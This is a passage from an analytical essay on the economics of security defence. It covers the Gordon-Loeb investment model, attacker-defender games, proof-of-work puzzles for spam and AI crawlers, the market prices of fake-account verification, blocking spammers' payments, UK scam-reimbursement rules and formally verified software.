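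People often quote the 37 percent figure without its assumptions, which are that the firm makes one decision about one threat, is indifferent to risk, and can't suffer a catastrophic loss. The model also assumes that new security has no fixed cost and that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that meet Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. With one condition relaxed, the share can approach 100 percent when a defence removes a threat completely and the last dollars spent on it are nearly as useful as the first. Replacing a vulnerable system may be like that, since a half-finished replacement protects very little. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later restatement of the model, mathematicians have extended the limit to many other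 curves, but it does not hold for every curve.

Gordon and Loeb's model also assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the firm does. AI makes this assumption harder to accept, because an attacker can respond cheaply to each new defence. Bono treats their model as the special case in which attackers don't respond. He argues that if a firm becomes good at sorting alerts, the attacker will flood it with more of them. In his model, such adaptation raises the amount worth spending.

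Gordon and Loeb's rule guards against inspection failure but can miss channel failure. With 1,000 phishing messages, users would lose $1,035 by keeping the mailbox open with a filter, but would give up only $1,000 by closing it. The filter still looks like an excellent investment because it costs $535, about 5 percent of the $10,000 they would lose by keeping the mailbox open without one.

### When attacks are too cheap to deter

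*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) adds an attacker who responds to the defender. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other reacts to it. Here the defender first pays for the ability to find flaws before an attacker does and the ability to repair the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees both investments and decides how hard to search for a flaw. The longer a break-in lasts, the more the attacker gains and the defender loses.

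The attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity ÷ cost of search

Either capability can therefore deter an attack, but if search costs an eighth as much, their product has to be eight times as large. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, where both rates start at 1, the product has to reach 4 at the normal cost of search and 32 at an eighth of that cost.

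At that lower cost, they compare a defender who can invest only in discovery with one who can also invest in repair. Their formulas also give the results for spending nothing extra and for deterring the attacker completely.

| Defender's choice when attacks are cheap | Chance of a break-in | Expected time compromised | Extra spending | Total cost, including losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 82% | 0.82 | 0 | 6.59 |
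| Best spending on discovery alone | 79% | 0.79 | 0.23 | 6.57 |
| Best spending on discovery and repair | 73% | 0.30 | 1.68 | 4.10 |
| Cheapest full deterrence | 0% | 0 | 7.80 | 7.80 |

Being able to invest in repair cuts the expected time compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 and the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. The best plan puts all of the extra money into repair, which barely reduces the number of break-ins but ends each one much sooner. Full deterrence is possible but would cost more than doing nothing, so the defender is right to accept some break-ins.

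Cheap attacks also change what the defender should buy. When searching costs 60 percent of the normal amount, deterrence is still worth paying for, and the best plan raises the discovery rate to about 3.7 and the repair rate to 1.8. When searching costs an eighth of normal, extra discovery is no longer worth buying, and the best repair rate is 2.4.

These figures are in model units, not dollars or days. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data", so a firm can't use the figures to decide how to divide its budget. The result also depends on harm growing steadily with time. That is a reasonable description of a spy reading a company's mail, or of the intruders who had access to Equifax's data for more than two months. It is a poor description of a fraudulent bank transfer, where most of the loss may occur within minutes. Repair can't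 begin until somebody notices the break-in, so a firm that relies on fast repair still has to pay for monitoring to shorten the attacks it failed to block.

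## Raising the attacker's cost without inspecting more

A defender can make attacks unprofitable without improving the filter. One more attempt is profitable when (1 − d)pV > a, so the defender can raise the attempt cost a, or lower the success probability p or the attacker's gain V. The phishing sender in the mailbox example spends 1 cent on a message that earns 2.5 cents on average, and any one of the changes in this table would end the profit.

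| Term | Now | Where the profit ends | Ways to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, d | 95% | 98% | a better filter |
| Attempt cost, a | 1 cent | 2.5 cents | computational postage, identity checks, deposits |
| Attacker's gain, V | $50 | $20 | blocking payments, closing money mules' accounts |
| Success probability, p | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 | phishing-resistant sign-in, safer software |

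Making banks repay victims changes none of these terms directly, but it gives banks a reason to change them.

### Computational postage

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that instead of charging senders money, a mail system should require their computers to solve a puzzle built from the message, the recipient's address and the time. Solving it might take 10 seconds, while the recipient's computer can check the answer in a hundredth of a second. In one of their puzzles, the sender's computer has to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. If the prime has 1,024 binary digits, finding the number takes about a thousand multiplications and checking it takes one.

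A ten-second puzzle hardly matters to somebody writing one letter, but a spammer with a million addresses has to solve a million of them, which would take one computer about 116 days. Friends could exempt each other from the puzzle. For bulk mail that people want, Dwork and Naor suggested that a trusted authority with a secret shortcut would solve the puzzles for a fee and could pass the money on to the recipients.

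Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed that a spammer with 100 computers needs to earn about $2 a day from each, half for running costs and half as pay. At 0.1 cents a message, a price that spammers had once charged, each computer has to send 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to deter the spammer. But spammers also use hijacked computers, and to keep a million of those from pushing spam above 1 percent of legitimate mail, the puzzle has to limit each one to 250 messages a day.

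| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per computer | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Room above the average honest computer's 60 messages | 8 times, allowing for spammers' faster machines | 4 times |
| Honest customers who exceed this in a day | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest customers who exceed the equivalent hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

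The last two rows come from data on about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent little mail, but a few sent a lot, and many sent their mail in a short burst after switching on the computer.

The slower puzzle would have hurt spammers too. Limited to 250 messages a day each, the 121,000 machines that the Cutwail botnet had online could have sent about 30 million messages a day. If the botnet cost $1,500 to $15,000 a week to maintain, sending a million messages would have cost $7 to $71, while Storm's pharmacy spam earned less than $8 per million. Phishing that earned more could have continued, and a puzzle hard enough to stop it would have shut out even more honest senders. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. CircleID also describes a proposed repair that gives easy puzzles to computers with a good record and hard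 ones to newcomers, but this requires a system for judging senders, which is a form of monitoring.

### Puzzles for crawlers and agents

Computational postage returned in 2025 as a defence against AI crawlers, which copy websites in bulk. Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before a page loads. People downloaded it nearly 200,000 times in about six months, and its users include UNESCO, according to Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. When the software project GNOME first turned it on, only about 3.2 percent of requests got through, according to the same article.

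The crawlers could easily have solved the puzzle. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated in August 2025 that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 guesses and that one answer gives a week's access. A free virtual machine from Google makes about two million guesses a second, so it could get a week's access to 11,508 sites, his rough count of those using Anubis, in six minutes. Most of the failed requests probably came from crawlers that weren't set up to run the puzzle, which their operators can change. People with slow devices complain that they can't get in. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's own documentation recommends puzzles only as a complement to stronger methods. One such method is fingerprinting, which requires the site to inspect visitors again, using technical details of the browser and connection to identify the program.

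*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) describes word puzzles that make an AI agent spend tokens. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. But after 11 minutes people had solved them only in part, while an agent solved them all in two to five minutes. A website for people therefore can't use these puzzles, though a service meant only for software could.

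For such services, *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes questions that a language model can answer but a simple script can't. Eight models got 96.5 percent of the answers right, using 1,647 extra tokens on average. Even if all were output tokens, they would cost 0.08 cents on GPT-6 Luna. The phishing sender could pay that and still make a profit of more than 1.4 cents a message. The test may keep out scripts that submit junk for almost nothing, but an attacker can pass it with the cheapest capable model, at a cost that falls with token prices.

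### Pricing the attacker's time

Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025) report far larger cost ratios in *Security Without Detection*, which describes a defence for small internet-connected devices. The defence combines puzzles with decoys, delays and padded replies that use up the attacker's bandwidth. Singh and colleagues calculate that 10,000 attempts would cost an attacker about $147 and the defender half a cent, a ratio of roughly 29,000 to 1.

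About 98 percent of the attacker's cost is waiting. The decoys turn 10,000 attempts into 13,000, and each is delayed 8 seconds, for a total of 29 hours. The calculation prices those hours at $50 each, as if a person had to watch. Its arithmetic is also wrong, since the stated inputs give $1,444 for waiting, not $144, and 32 cents for computing, not $3.20.

| Attacker's cost for 10,000 attempts | As published | Recalculated | Recalculated, waiting at 1 cent an hour |
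|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $3.20 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Waiting | $144 | $1,444 | $0.29 |
| Ratio to the defender's half a cent | about 29,000 | about 289,000 | about 120 |

Singh and colleagues assume that the defender's own computing costs one cent an hour. That is a much better price to assume for an attacker's program, which can wait unattended and attack other devices in the meantime.

In tests on 20 devices, defending against a password-guessing attack cost 82 cents, not half a cent. The attacker's cost was again $147, for a ratio of 179 to 1. If that $147 is also mostly waiting time priced at $50 an hour, the attacker spent only about 61 cents, less than the defender. The defence slowed the attack 32-fold, but 62 percent of attempts to break in this way still succeeded, and an attacker who adapted to the defence was slowed only 4.2-fold. Slowing an attack still helps a defender who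 has a monitor, because it leaves more time to notice the attack.

### What a fake account costs

A service can also raise the cost of the identity behind a message. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards defeat this check by receiving the codes for customers who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracks these sellers' daily prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

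The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies the earlier formula for random inspection, on the assumption that replacing a closed account costs only the price of a verification.

| Country of registration | Price of one verification | Share of mail a filter must inspect to deter the phishing sender |
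|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 10% |
| Australia | $3.24 | 14% |
| United States | $0.26 | 68% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 86% |
| Russia | $0.08 | 89% |

At Japanese prices, the filter could leave nine in ten messages unchecked. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and because of photo ID rules.

A high price for verifying an account in one country does little to stop an attacker who can register in another. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers knowing where it was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so an attacker posing as a local needs a local number. Verifications for WhatsApp and Telegram average $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.08 for Meta, and the prices for the two apps rose by 15 and 12 percent before national elections.

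Platforms can raise the real price of a fake account by rejecting phone numbers that don't belong to a physical SIM card. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked over 90 percent of the time. At 26 cents a try, the less reliable seller's customers would pay about $1.24 for each working account.

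Laws against the sellers have had mixed results. Britain made SIM-card farms illegal in April 2025. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers suspended sales of Russian numbers, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a stricter scheme, in which a real person vouches for every program that visits a site and can hold only a limited number of identities there. It responds to evidence that puzzles and similar tests no longer stop automated visitors. A scammer could still pay people to vouch, but would run out of willing people long before running out of phone numbers. An official identity can link what honest users do on different sites, so any such scheme has to prove that a visitor is a person without revealing which one.

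### Deposits

A refundable deposit charges mainly the people whose submissions are worthless. Suppose curl had kept its average bounty of $1,100 and asked for a $50 deposit with each report, returned if the report was genuine. Someone whose reports are genuine 1 percent of the time would expect to earn $11 in bounties and lose $49.50 in deposits per report, while someone who is right 15 percent of the time would expect to earn $165 and lose $42.50. A reporter would have to be right at least 4.3 percent of the time to break even, whereas with no deposit and cheap AI, one success in 185,000 was enough.

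A deposit works only alongside a reward. Curl no longer pays bounties, so even a volunteer who is right nine times in ten would lose $5 a report on average. A deposit also wouldn't have solved curl's problem in 2026, when most of the extra work came from better reports. Reviewers would still have to read every report to decide who gets the money back, and they would argue with reporters over the many reports that describe an ordinary bug but not a vulnerability.

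Deposits are easier to run where a business relationship already exists. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012) that banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a high-risk online shop's card revenue for 90 to 180 days, to cover claims if the shop disappears or its customers demand refunds.

### Blocking the payments

Those holdbacks helped make payments a weak point for spammers. In a 2011 study summarised by McCoy and colleagues, Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95 percent of the spam they examined. A spammer could replace a blocked web domain within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks, and the seller might lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in holdbacks.

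Owners of drug and software brands soon began to use this by buying goods from the spammers' shops, finding out which bank took the payment and complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues kept placing their own orders for about two years and recorded what happened after each of 233 merchant accounts stopped being used.

| What happened next | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, after a complaint | Software sellers, no complaint | Software sellers, after a complaint |
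|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller moved to another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove most pharmacies to a new bank but didn't put more of them out of business. The software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, although this estimate is based on only 16 accounts. The campaign against them covered the whole trade and pursued each new account they opened. In November 2011 one group closed while it looked for another bank, and a forum user soon wrote that all the others had closed too.

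Rao and Reiley warn that cures for spam may overlook the spammers' ability to adapt, and the pharmacies did adapt. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones, which gave the brand owner less ground for complaint. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 only about 30 percent did. Other pharmacies tried to keep out investigators by demanding identity documents from new customers. One of their advertisers complained that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed. Evasion therefore cost the sellers money even when it worked, because the checks also put off buyers.

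### Is there a bottleneck in cryptocurrency?

vDOS, an attack-for-hire service that flooded websites with traffic until they failed, offers some evidence. Researchers posed as customers to find the PayPal accounts of vDOS and similar services, and PayPal seized the accounts. According to PYMNTS, vDOS's monthly revenue fell from over $42,000 to just over $20,000. The service switched to Bitcoin, but *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found from its leaked database that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch too.

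This is weaker evidence about scams. A vDOS customer who found Bitcoin troublesome could give up, but a romance scammer can spend weeks helping a victim buy it. A smart-contract thief doesn't need a customer to pay, because the stolen property is already cryptocurrency.

Payments can still be blocked where ordinary money is exchanged for cryptocurrency or back again, because victims usually buy the cryptocurrency with money from a bank and most thieves eventually want to convert it back. But nothing in the evidence suggests that these exchanges are concentrated in a few firms, as payments were in three banks in 2011, and sellers on the Huione marketplace moved elsewhere when the US Treasury cut it off. It may be easier for the victim's own bank to act, since it can stop the money before it becomes cryptocurrency.

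### Making banks repay victims

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay up to £85,000 to most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades the victim to send the money. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that the sender's and receiver's firms share the liability. This gives the receiving firm a reason to refuse money mules as customers, which would reduce V by making stolen money harder to collect.

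The rule moves much of the loss L to firms that can prevent it. British firms repaid 88 percent of lost money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The industry reported 61 percent for 2024, on a somewhat different set of cases. The mailbox provider that bore only a tenth of its customers' losses did better with its filter off. If it bore 88 percent, the filter would save it $836 and cost $107.

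The rule's effect on fraud is less certain. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* describes an evaluation for the regulator, which found that losses over Britain's main instant-payment system fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams and that firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most. We would expect this if the new liability was working. But UK Finance, which represents the banks, reports that this kind of fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025.

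The two counts use different dates. Frontier Economics assigned each scam to the day the victim paid and compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023. UK Finance uses the day the firm closed the claim, so its 2025 total includes some earlier scams. Frontier's method misses recent victims who haven't yet realised what happened, and Frontier accepts that it can't draw conclusions about long-running scams. The evidence for a fall is therefore stronger for quick frauds, such as fake sales, than for romance and investment scams.

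A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports no evidence that customers take significantly less care because banks cover their losses, or that firms have left the market. Firms rejected 3 percent of claims because the customer had been too careless. But the evaluation covers only one year, and repayments reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest so far, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

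A bank that has to repay victims may well inspect more payments and delay more honest ones, so the rule doesn't necessarily reduce monitoring. Its advantage is that the bank now has to compare the cost of those checks with the losses it would otherwise have to pay.

Chargebacks are a similar system for card payments. A cardholder can dispute a purchase months later, and if the shop has vanished, its bank has to cover the refund, so banks hold back part of a shop's proceeds and avoid risky shops. McCoy and colleagues describe how sellers of fake antivirus software got around this by granting just enough refunds to keep disputes below the level that would attract attention. A bank transfer is harder to reverse than a card purchase because no shop's bank is holding back part of the proceeds. The British rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency transfers, since it applies to only two domestic payment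 systems (Frontier Economics, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, 2026).

### Removing flaws at the source

Safer software lowers p without anyone having to recognise an attack. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is entitled to use. Attackers commonly exploit such errors to take control of programs written in older languages such as C. The protection covers all errors of this kind, including those nobody has discovered.

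A memory-safe language doesn't prevent mistakes in what the program is meant to do. The smart contract that let any user take ownership of it would have been just as easy to rob if it had been written in one. Rewriting old software is also expensive and can introduce new bugs, so many projects use a safer language only for new code and for the parts most exposed to attackers.

Machine-checked proofs can rule out logic errors too. A programmer states a property in mathematical form, such as "only the owner can transfer ownership", and writes a proof that the code always satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. The proof guarantees only the stated property, so someone has to choose the right properties. A contract that refused every transaction would satisfy the ownership property but be useless, like the crude patches that locked out ordinary users.

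Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software because they took so much labour. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. It was completed in 2009 and took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. At $200,000 a person-year, that is $4 million, or about $460 a line.

AI can do much of this work because the proof checker gives it the same kind of clear signal that helps an attacker's agent. The AI can try thousands of proof steps, and the checker rejects the wrong ones, whereas a plausible but false bug report can slip through. Suppose a company wants to prove 2,000 lines of exposed code, which would save it $30,000 a year on monitoring. At seL4's price, the proof costs $920,000 and takes 31 years to pay for itself. If AI cuts the price by nine tenths, it takes about three years. The savings are invented,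 but the example shows why cheaper proofs can matter more than cheaper inspection. The company pays for the proof once, however many attacks arrive, though it has to repair the proof whenever the code changes.

People still have to decide what to prove and check that the mathematical statement means what they intended. The proof also doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake page. A company with perfect code could stop looking for attacks on that code, but it would still have to watch its accounts.
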